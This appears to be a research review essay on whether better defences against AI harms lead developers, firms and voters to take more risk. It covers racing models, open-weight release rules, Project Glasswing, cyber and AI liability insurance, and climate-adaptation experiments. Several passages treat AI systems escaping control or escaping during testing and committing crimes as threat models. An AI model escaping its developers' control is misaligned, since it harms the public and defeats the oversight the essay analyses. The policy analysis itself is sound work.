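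A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is the same anywhere above the threshold. If that rate is below (1−g)(α−β), firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1−g)α, they can sustain pacing but not an endless race. If it is between the two, either pacing or an endless race can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

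Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the disaster rate is 0.3. If g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If g is 0.9, the limits are 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can pace. At this higher g, the threshold moves fast enough that a firm keeping level with it gives up only a tenth of its top speed, so it has little to gain by racing ahead.

Adaptation could affect firms in this model in two opposite ways. It could make the threshold rise faster, which would encourage them to wait. It could also make being above the threshold less dangerous, which would encourage them to go ahead. With g at 0.9, cutting the disaster rate from 0.3 to 0.05 would make firms race again. A programme that will protect most hospitals within a year gives a developer a reason to wait until then. A good emergency response doesn't, because it is useful whether or not the developer waited.

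*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can stop developing but cannot start again. While the risk is low compared with the extra profit, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. Protection that lowered the risk would therefore move that point further away. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he thought he would. Better protection might make developers less willing to stop together, but for now rivals are the main obstacle to a pause.

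*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the gain from better safety research is lost because labs race faster in response. In the model, three labs compete to finish first and share the risk that one of their systems escapes control. At baseline, each uses half its computing power for research on more capable models, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capabilities research to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

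These percentages come from an illustrative scenario rather than data on real labs, and the extra safety comes from research on AI systems, not from adaptation. The most useful result may be that less productive safety research can also make the labs race even harder. When it is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, they use 95% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. Each month of delay then adds too little safety to be worth the wait. A developer may therefore be reckless either because protection has improved or because it is improving too slowly.

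One relevant experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), put people in pairs and had each person choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but added to their risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no significant difference in how often people made the unsafe choice. Players were more likely to make it after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to make it more often than those who were ahead.

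If companies behave like the players in the experiment, competition may affect their decisions so much more than risk does that better protection hardly changes them. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, so the result does not show how people respond when someone else becomes safer. Finding no difference in behavior between two high levels of risk is also weak evidence that risk doesn't matter.

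### Release rules that depend on society's defences

Some developers may soon make it a policy to adjust their releases to society's defences. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, have written a framework for publishing model weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Under the framework, developers judge how dangerous a release is from where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a skilled team could make it do after removing its safeguards. They then compare the danger with societal resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience can come from public education about misinformation, better cybersecurity, or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year can therefore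 become acceptable the next if resilience improves.

This is sensible in principle, since a rule that ignored defences would block useful models long after the danger had passed. But Tse and colleagues give no scale for resilience and leave the decision to an overall judgement, so a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to judge resilience to be high. The framework also leaves unclear whose resilience should count. It refers to the society that receives the model, but anyone in the world can download published weights and use them against a hospital in the country with the weakest defences.

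Developers could also argue that releasing a model itself makes society safer. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, around the safeguards on a model that the developer hosts. They mention, but do not pursue, the argument that open-weight models will offset their danger by improving societal resilience. Tse and colleagues give this argument some support, because defenders can run such models on their own computers, adapt them and respond to attacks more quickly. But attackers can download the model on the same day as defenders, who still need time to repair their systems. A developer that relied on this argument could release a model before the defences that the release was supposed to create existed.

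Under a rule with a fixed risk limit, better protection may not reduce harm at all, because developers can respond by releasing more dangerous models. Suppose a developer will release any model whose expected harm is at most $1 million a year, and it always builds up to that limit. If better protection halves the harm from every model, the developer can release models that would have caused $2 million of harm before, and the harm returns to $1 million. The offset is 100% however good the protection is. The evidence on cars counts against the idea that drivers aim for a constant level of risk, but a company could adopt that aim as its policy. Society could still benefit, because it would get more capable models for the same amount of harm, but not if the limit was too high to begin with or the developer had overestimated the protection.

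### The adaptation buffer, Mythos and GLM-5.3

Even if no developer deliberately published a dangerous model, dangerous abilities would spread as they became cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasing surveillance and become less and less effective. Toner proposes preparing for an ability during the time before it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer. For example, operators of critical infrastructure could rework their security.

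Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising sooner that an ability is coming. Toner does not promise that it will be long enough, because progress might be too fast, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

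Project Glasswing is an attempt to use such a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. The members, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, were to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) think the head start is valuable but easy to waste. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. Many vulnerable older people were still unvaccinated when the policy ended, and a wave of deaths followed. The Glasswing partners are among the best-equipped defenders in the world, but hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to install what the partners produce. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments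 to identify the most exposed organisations, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to help. There may not be much time, because open-weight models have tended to trail the leading ones by about eight months.

Withholding a model also delays its benefits, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes the developer's claims about the danger harder to check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

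On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which is a form of restriction rather than adaptation. The order of events does not show whether the repairs made under Glasswing led Anthropic to release the model to the public sooner.

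Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff and cite a company statement from August 2026, report that vetted security partners tested the model first, under controlled conditions, because it could be misused. Z.AI then gave wider access, including through its own servers, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Those conditions concern the model and the company's readiness. Tse and colleagues do not mention any improvement in society's defences that had to happen first, even though the framework in which they describe the release makes resilience part of the decision.

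Both cases show that developers can hold a model back and that defenders can use the time, but neither shows that a developer released a model because society had become safer. Nobody appears to have measured whether better defences lead developers to release models. Measuring this would be difficult because there are few leading developers and few major releases, and a release that follows an improvement in defences might be a response to a rival's new model. Developers could make it easier by publishing, with each release, what they had assumed about society's defences and what they would have done if those defences had been weaker.

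### Waiting for defences and overestimating them

An earlier release can result from faster protection rather than from something going wrong. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run software with a flaw that a new model can exploit, and 100 of them repair it each month. A developer will publish the model once no more than 200 hospitals are exposed, so it waits eight months. If a government programme doubles the rate of repairs from the start, the developer waits only four months.

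The programme protected many hospitals earlier, including against attackers who had other tools, and the public got a useful model four months sooner. This is how adaptation is meant to work, and Bernardi and colleagues had it in mind when they argued that adaptation could make open release less dangerous. Someone who looked only at the day of release would miss these benefits, because 200 hospitals are exposed that day in both cases.

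The result is much worse if the developer overestimates how many hospitals are protected. Suppose it counts every hospital that has received the repair, but only half of those have installed it. After four months, 800 hospitals have received the repair and 400 have installed it, so 600 are exposed on the day of release instead of 200. The mistake is easy to make because, as Ee and Kraprayoon explain, administrators have to test an update before they install it.

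In Trammell's model, such a mistake can greatly reduce the chance of survival. When k is 1 and S is 2, a lab that knows S chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. A lab that wrongly believes S is 4 chooses C = 3, expecting a 47% chance of survival, but the real chance is 22%.

Accurate information is not enough either. The developer that counted half the harm knew exactly how well protection worked, and it still doubled the harm when protection improved. In the hospital example, the developer chose the limit of 200, and the hospitals might have chosen a lower one. An outside body with no stake in the release could help by checking how many hospitals had installed the repair and setting the limit. It would also help if the developer named in advance the defences it was waiting for. Otherwise, it could decide to publish for commercial reasons and look for evidence of resilience afterwards.

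### Releases that cannot be undone

A company that hosts a model can close an abuser's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can copy them indefinitely and strip out the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, and keeping that choice is worth more when the developer is unsure how good society's defences are.

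The earlier example shows how much this can matter if its figures are treated as yearly amounts. In this version, the developer that counts half the harm believes protection prevents three quarters of the harm, but it prevents only a quarter. The developer releases as much as it can, at c = 4, expecting harm of 20 a year, and the actual harm is 60 a year. If it hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, the total harm is about 15. If it has published the weights, the harm continues at 60 a year until defences improve. Had it known how much harm protection prevents, it would have chosen a c of about 2.7, with harm of about 27 a year.

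Withdrawing a hosted model is only a partial remedy, because thieves keep any files they have already stolen. An open release adds little danger if attackers can already download a similar model for free, although Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up.

The risk from open weights also has to remain acceptable long after release. A government may cut the budget for the defences that justified publication, or attackers may learn to get more out of an old model. A developer that hosts its model can then tighten access, but one that has published the weights has to rely on others to restore the defences. The decision to publish should therefore depend on how long the protection is likely to last as well as how good it is now.

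Developers also decide separately, so the average developer's response to better protection is a poor guide to the risk. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If nine developers hold back but a tenth overestimates society's defences and releases its model, attackers still get a dangerous model.

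## Insurance, public rescue and weaker precautions

Insurance and government rescue can lead a company to give less weight to harm in its decisions, because someone else pays for part of it. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and drug research provides almost no evidence about it, since no programme compensates drug users for an overdose. The public may pay for the ambulance and the hospital bed, but the user still suffers the brain damage or dies. A company can pass on much more of its losses. If hackers stop its factories or its AI system wipes a customer's records, most of the damage is financial, and an insurer or a government can pay for it.

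### Preventing harm and paying for it

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $1 million. Staff training costs $30,000 a year and halves that chance. The table shows what the firm does with no outside help, with a free national filter that also halves the chance, and with insurance that pays 80% of any loss.

| | Yearly saving to the firm from training | Does it train? | Expected yearly loss | Who bears the loss |
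|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | $50,000 | Yes | $50,000 | Firm |
| Free filter | $25,000 | No | $50,000 | Firm |
| Insurance, fixed premium | $10,000 | No | $100,000 | Firm $20,000, insurer $80,000 |
| Insurance, premium depends on training | $50,000 | Yes | $50,000 | Firm $10,000, insurer $40,000 |

With the filter, the training no longer saves enough to justify its price, so the firm drops it. This crowding out cancels the filter's whole effect on losses. But the firm is $30,000 better off, and its choice harms nobody else unless a break-in also harms its customers. With fixed-price insurance, dropping the training saves the firm $30,000 and adds $50,000 to expected losses, of which the insurer bears $40,000.

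Strict moral hazard therefore comes mainly from remedies that pay for damage, and much less from defences that prevent it. Even then, a payment makes the person who causes harm less careful only if it covers costs that person would otherwise have paid. If a bank must refund customers who fall for fraud, the customers have less reason to be careful, but the bank has more reason to stop suspicious transfers.

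### Car insurance and traffic deaths

Some of the best evidence that insurance makes people less careful comes from a study of US traffic deaths. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. Because places with more uninsured drivers also differ from others in other ways, they used the laws as a natural experiment and looked only at the changes in insurance that the laws caused. When the share of uninsured drivers fell by one percentage point, traffic deaths rose by about 2%. No-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6%.

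The 2% figure is hard to take literally. If the newly insured drivers had been as dangerous as the average driver, they would have accounted for about 1% of deaths. To add another 2%, they would have had to become three times as dangerous. People who avoid buying insurance may already be worse drivers, which makes the figure a little more plausible. The estimate also lost statistical significance when Cohen and Dehejia used only the years close to each law, though that left them with a third of the data. A later study of US states from 1982 to 2006, *On the Road Again*, found higher death rates where states required drivers to carry more insurance. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size.

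In other work, Cohen and Liran Einav found no such increase in deaths when they studied laws requiring seat belts. Cohen and Dehejia leave the reason for the difference open. One possible explanation is that a belted driver who hits a pedestrian is still liable for the injury, while an insured driver can leave the bill to the insurer. Two studies can't establish this, but it fits the distinction between preventing harm and paying for it.

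### Cyber insurance and security

In theory, cyber insurance could make firms either more careful or less. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* argues that if insurers can observe a firm's security and tie the premium to it, insured firms will spend more on protecting themselves. If insurers cannot do this, firms may neglect security once they have cover.

The evidence that insured firms neglect security comes mainly from comparing them with uninsured firms. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) used daily security ratings of large and medium-sized US companies from October 2022 to October 2023. It found that insured firms tended to have worse security and suffer more attacks, and concluded that they were using insurance as a substitute for defences. But firms already at greater risk have more reason to buy insurance, which would produce the same pattern even if insurance changed nobody's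 behaviour.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen tried to separate the two explanations with data from one of the largest insurance brokers. According to a summary by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, firms with past incidents or poor security ratings were more likely to buy cover between 2019 and 2022. But Ning found no evidence that their security got worse or that they had more incidents after they bought it.

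Marsh's *MythBusters* reports a similar result for ransomware. Marsh and the same university used more than ten years of records on Marsh clients with revenue under $1 billion. They grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that did not. Attacks did not become significantly more likely after the purchase. Marsh concludes that buying insurance "does not increase ransomware risk", but failing to find a significant increase does not show that there was none. As an insurance broker, Marsh also has a financial interest in this conclusion, and its data may overlap with Ning's.

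These two studies are still better evidence than the comparison of security ratings, because they follow firms over time. Their results suggest that a large increase in successful attacks is unlikely among the firms they cover. But they measure the net effect, so they could miss neglect by some firms if insurers' requirements made others more careful.

Surveys suggest that insurers have some influence. In one that the Geneva Association cites, 76% of companies had invested more in security to apply for cover. The survey came from Sophos, which sells security products, and it doesn't show whether the companies maintained their defences after insurers approved them.

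Insurance also leaves firms with a good part of the loss. The Geneva Association reports that, in recent years, payouts to small and medium-sized firms covered close to 70% of the average cost of an incident. Customers may also leave, and an insurer that pays to restore a firm's files can't easily win them back.

### How insurers encourage care

The simplest method is to make the customer pay part of each loss, usually the first part, called a deductible. In the example above, the training reduces the chance of a loss by only five percentage points, so a deductible alone would have to exceed $600,000 to make the training worthwhile. A deductible that large would leave the firm paying most of the loss it wanted to insure.

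An insurer can instead reduce the premium for firms that take precautions. The training already saves the firm $10,000 in losses it would otherwise pay itself, so any discount above $20,000 is enough to make the training worthwhile. The firm keeps its coverage, but the insurer has to know whether the firm trains its staff.

Cyber insurers often do not know how secure their customers are. Ning found that they relied heavily on questionnaires in which applicants assess their own security. Outside ratings may predict claims better, but they made little difference to premiums. Insurers mostly limited how much they would pay, especially to large firms, rather than charging riskier customers more. A limit leaves the firm exposed to very large losses but gives it no extra reason to prevent losses below the limit.

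Timing weakens the incentive too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) points out that traditional insurers can lower premiums only when they write or renew a policy. A firm that improves its security in February may wait until December for a lower premium. The discount may also be too small, since saving $10,000 on a premium won't persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

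Insurers can also refuse cover. Allianz turned away an airport that, among other failings, did not require a second proof of identity for remote logins. Policies can exclude some losses, and an insurer may refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's conditions. These threats are less effective if the customer can easily find a less strict insurer. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports Fitch Ratings figures showing that the number of US cyber policies rose by about 34% in 2025 while total premiums rose by nearly 11%, so the average premium fell by about 17%. Part of that fall may have come from small firms buying cheap policies, but Fitch also describes prices as softer.

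Insurers may also encourage firms to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than from attacks. The Geneva Association notes that after a cyberattack, legal worries can discourage specialists from recording how they repaired the system. That may help the firm in court, but it makes it harder for the firm and its insurer to learn from the attack.

### Expecting a government rescue

A firm that expects the government to rescue it has an unwritten insurance policy with no premium, deductible or security requirements. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard", and most research on it concerns floods.

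*Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) used a 2010 survey of 548 households near the Gulf Coast. Those who thought they would qualify for a federal grant to repair their homes were between 25% and 42% less likely to have flood insurance. An earlier analysis of the same survey had found the opposite pattern. The 2021 paper got its result by using past aid payments and local political representation to isolate differences in what people expected, so the result is convincing only if those factors affected insurance solely through expectations of aid.

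The effect was smaller in insurance records from 2000 to 2011. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, found that aid grants reduced the following year's cover by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%. The grants did not reduce the number of people with insurance, probably because recipients have to buy a policy. Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect.

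An uninsured household has more to lose from a flood, so going without insurance does not necessarily mean being careless. Landry and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether people who expect aid take fewer physical precautions. In New York City, homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their houses above flood level, but German homeowners who expected aid did more to protect their homes.

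The British government faced a similar problem after a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025. The company reportedly had no cyber insurance (TechRadar, *Jaguar Land Rover facing costs of "millions per week" following cyberattack*), and it later reported losing £50 million a week in production. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company. In RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025), cyber security researcher Jamie MacColl warned that other companies might decide not to buy insurance or invest in security. Firms that skipped insurance would also escape any security requirements an insurer might have imposed.

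Nurse, Johansmeyer and Mott (2025), in *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack shows that governments must provide post-incident support*, argue that cautious help can prevent lasting unemployment and lost investment, but accept that governments should design it so that companies don't take excessive risks. The loan guarantee was a fairly mild form of rescue, because the company still has to repay the loan. The flood evidence gives some reason to think loans harm incentives less than grants do, though a carmaker may not respond as a household does.

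The flood rules also suggest a way to limit the damage. A government could help a company's workers and suppliers at once, but require the company itself to buy insurance and meet security standards before it receives any aid. The government would have to announce these conditions before an attack, so that the company could take precautions in time.

### Companies that deploy AI agents

A company that deploys an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, can harm people who had no say in the decision. For example, an agent that handles refunds might expose other people's bank details. The company is like a driver with liability insurance, except that a careless driver may also die in the crash, while the company may face only some bad publicity and a higher premium.

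Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that moral hazard is usually greater when insurance covers harm to others than when it covers the customer's own losses. Being compensated for their own losses does not remove all of a customer's reasons to avoid an accident. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

Many businesses may already have insurance that covers their AI agents without having asked for it. Trout explains that few policies mention AI, but that brokers expect existing ones to pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as false information and copyright violations. Courts also tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous. This "silent" cover is bad for safety because the insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having asked how the customer supervises it. A business that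 has a person check every large payment then pays the same premium as one that does not supervise its agent.

Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes a careful company more careful, since it will have to pay for any harm itself. But if the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing.

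Insurance can even make companies with few assets more careful. Suppose a start-up worth $5 million deploys an agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose no more than $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year. A safety measure that halves the chance would save it $25,000 a year. If the law required it to insure the whole $100 million, at a premium equal to the expected damage, the same measure would save it $500,000 a year.

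Trout cites evidence from environmental accidents that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes in this way. That seems to conflict with the car study, in which compulsory insurance led to more deaths, but the way premiums are set could explain the difference. Drivers who pay the same premium however carefully they drive have less reason to take care, whereas lowering a company's premium when it becomes safer rewards precautions. Whether compulsory insurance would help with AI agents depends on how well insurers can judge the safety of the companies that run them, and nobody has yet shown that insurers can do this.

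### Insurance for AI developers

Trout applies the same reasoning to the companies that build the most capable models. Developers may take too little care because they are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research for free, or their founders are too optimistic. An insurer could correct some of this by charging now for a disaster that might happen years later, and by paying for research that benefits all its customers, as American car insurers did when they funded an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes.

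Trout does not think this will happen without government action. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Developers currently have so little insurance against such a catastrophe that it can hardly be making them reckless about one.

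Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. The insurer would be a specialist, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and no developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because a rival's accident would cost it money. Insurance would not cover deliberate attacks, but it might reduce accidents such as a model escaping during testing and committing crimes.

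If cyber insurers still struggle to tell a careful firm from a careless one after thousands of claims, insurers will find it even harder to judge a developer's chance of causing a disaster that has never happened. The Geneva Association notes that in the late nineteenth century insurers took years to discover that sprinklers reduced fire claims, even though fires were common. Trout replies that insurers are better than most companies at thinking about rare disasters, partly because regulators force them to. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Holding that capital shows they can prepare for a large loss, but not that they can tell which developer is more likely to cause one.

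### Liability caps and nuclear power

Some of the same questions arose when the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a possible accident, and power companies did not want to risk bankruptcy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the insurance that was available, added government cover and limited their total liability, initially to $560 million.

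Trout describes the government's pricing as poor because it charged essentially flat rates, so operators of safer reactors did not pay less. But the Act did lead private companies to take on more of the risk. The government later phased out most of its own cover because of worries about charity hazard, and replaced it with a scheme in which all reactor owners share the cost if one reactor has a serious accident.

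This arrangement gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, but the cap still distorts their choices. Suppose an AI developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the law limits its liability to $20 billion.

| Safety measure | Yearly benefit to society | Yearly saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the accident | $50 million | $10 million |
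| Halves the damage if it happens | $50 million | $0 |

The developer has too little reason to prevent the accident and no reason to limit its size, because it would owe $20 billion either way. Better emergency shutdown procedures might prevent $50 billion in damage but save the company nothing. A government that capped liability would therefore need to require such measures directly.

Bankruptcy already limits what a small developer can be made to pay, so a $20 billion legal cap on liability would change little for a company worth $1 billion. If the law also required that company to insure itself up to the cap, it might become more careful. For the largest developers, a cap would mostly just shield them from liability. Trout estimates that $20 billion is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that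 much themselves.

Developers could still expect a government rescue if the cap were removed from the law. If a developer's models ran hospitals and banks, a government might save the company from bankruptcy to keep those services running. Trout thinks governments cannot credibly promise never to do this. A government would have less need for that promise if it arranged in advance for another company to take over the essential services, because it could then protect the hospitals and banks without rescuing the developer's shareholders.

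## Whether adaptation weakens support for restricting AI

Adaptation could also increase risk by weakening political support for restricting AI. Voters and lawmakers who believe that hospitals and banks can withstand AI-assisted attacks may see less need for laws that limit AI models. Harm could then rise even if no attacker or developer responded to the protection itself, because a developer that had always wanted to release a dangerous model would no longer face a law against it.

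Voters meet some of the conditions for an offset. They can choose which policies to support, and many would suffer in a large attack. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. If adaptation made AI seem less risky, some of that support might disappear. The survey can't show that it would, because it found only a correlation, which a general distrust of technology could explain.

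Voters can respond only to protection they have heard of. A well-known programme that protects nobody could therefore cause a law restricting AI to lose majority support, while a very effective repair of hospital software might go unnoticed and change no votes.

### Old drug laws and new AI laws

Harm reduction usually arrived after prohibition. The US Congress banned the production of heroin in 1924, about sixty years before the country's first syringe programmes. There are now hundreds of these programmes, and heroin is still illegal. Protecting users evidently did not end an established ban, but that is little evidence of whether protection can stop a new law from passing. Anyone who wants to legalise heroin has to win a majority for changing a ban that police and courts have worked with for generations, while opponents of a new AI law only have to prevent a majority.

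The main restrictions on AI are at this earlier stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most of what developers do to manage risk is voluntary, and a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some of it into law. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and then revoked them. A three-percentage-point fall in support would hardly threaten the ban on heroin, but it could defeat an AI bill backed by 52% of legislators.

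### Climate adaptation and support for cutting emissions

The closest experiments are about climate change, where cutting emissions is the counterpart to restricting AI. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) set out two opposite predictions in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*. Talk of adaptation might make people care less about emissions by making climate change look manageable, or care more by showing them how much adapting will cost.

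Most results are closer to the second prediction or show no effect. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments and found no sign that discussing adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions. In the first experiment, political moderates who learned about adaptation gave climate change a higher priority, but the second did not replicate this result.

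Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers, who would have to do much of the work themselves. Of these, 369 answered the main question. One group watched a 90-second cartoon about how cover crops, which protect the soil, could help a farm adapt to climate change. Another watched one about how the same crops could help slow climate change, and a third watched nothing. Afterwards, 75% of the adaptation group supported a national plan to cut farm emissions, compared with 66% of the second group and 54% of the third. On a seven-point scale, the adaptation group's support was 0.44 points higher than that of the group with no video.

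That gap probably overstates the video's effect. Before the videos, the adaptation group already averaged 4.8 on the same scale and the no-video group 4.5. This difference was not statistically significant, but it could account for a good part of the final gap. The effects of the two videos did not differ significantly, so a reminder of climate change may matter more than adaptation in particular. The videos also made no difference to how many farmers later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops (about 16% in every group). The study is decent evidence that hearing about adaptation did not make these farmers complacent, but weaker evidence that it made them keener to cut emissions.

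Byfuglien and colleagues also describe five experiments that Urban and others ran in four countries. In two of them, thinking about adaptation beforehand improved people's attitudes to cutting emissions.

### Climate engineering as a backup plan

Researchers have run more experiments on solar geoengineering. Like adaptation, it would reduce the damage from greenhouse gases without reducing the gases.

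Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, analysed the answers of 2,284 Americans who thought the study was about current topics. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, which helped to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then donate their earnings from the study to a climate charity or click on a climate petition. They also said how much they supported a carbon tax and whether they meant to reduce their own emissions.

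People who read about geoengineering did not differ significantly from those who read about racism on any of the five measures. Their support for a carbon tax was 0.084 points lower on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance, and further tests ruled out a change of more than about 0.21 points in either direction.

The comparison with people who read about ordinary emissions cuts is a little less reassuring. On only one of the five measures, intention to reduce their own emissions, they averaged 3.45 on a five-point scale, while the geoengineering group averaged 3.25. Still, talk of a backup plan could do some harm by replacing talk about prevention, even if it convinces nobody that prevention is unnecessary.

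*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, run on Facebook with about 340,000 people. It tested whether mentioning climate engineering changed how people responded to messages from a large US environmental charity. The mention made little or no difference in either direction, except when the messenger or the message was extreme.

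Some studies did find an effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe one by Raimi and others in which reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. How much it fell depended on how the text described the technology. In another study, by Cherry and others, similar information increased support for a carbon tax. If the description of AI defences matters as much, a government that presents them as a solution risks losing more support for restricting AI than one that presents them as a partial backup.

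Officials may also worry too much about complacency. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups of players try to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player acting as the policymaker. Players acting as citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers to some extent expected them to. An official who made the same mistake about AI might refuse to fund useful defences.

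These results may not carry over to AI. Many people have held opinions about climate change for decades, so a short text is unlikely to change their minds, whereas opinions about AI are newer. Solar geoengineering is also alarming, and the idea that scientists might have to dim the sun can make climate change seem more serious. A hospital with working backups might reassure people more because it isn't alarming.

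### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether learning about adaptation to AI changes support for restricting it. In the nearest one, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 Americans saw either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation, which shows that good news about AI can weaken support for controlling it. But those messages were about AI doing less damage or more good than people thought, not about society's ability to cope with the damage.

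Another hint comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll that asked 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 about data centres in their area. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred a ban. When the alternative came with safety and security requirements and job protections, only 38% did. Support for a ban therefore depends a good deal on the alternative. However, most of the safeguards in the question were rules for AI systems, so these voters were mainly trading a strict restriction for a milder one. The poll does not show whether they would have accepted adaptation measures, such as better-defended hospitals, instead.

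The missing experiment would be easy to run. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine that a company's AI model had feelings. It told some that there were safeguards against the model suffering, others that there were none, and the rest nothing about safeguards, then asked whether they supported the project. A similar study could describe how hospitals and power grids are defended against attacks, then ask whether people support a specific AI law. It should include a group that reads about the attacks but not the defences, to separate the effect of the defences from the effect of being reminded of the danger.

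### Companies, officials and public opinion

Even a good experiment on voters would measure only part of the political effect. Wagner, who helped to run the Facebook study, said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. In a reply to *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Corry (2025) similarly objects that small changes in opinion after people read a short text do not show whether geoengineering would delay emissions cuts once it became a serious policy option.

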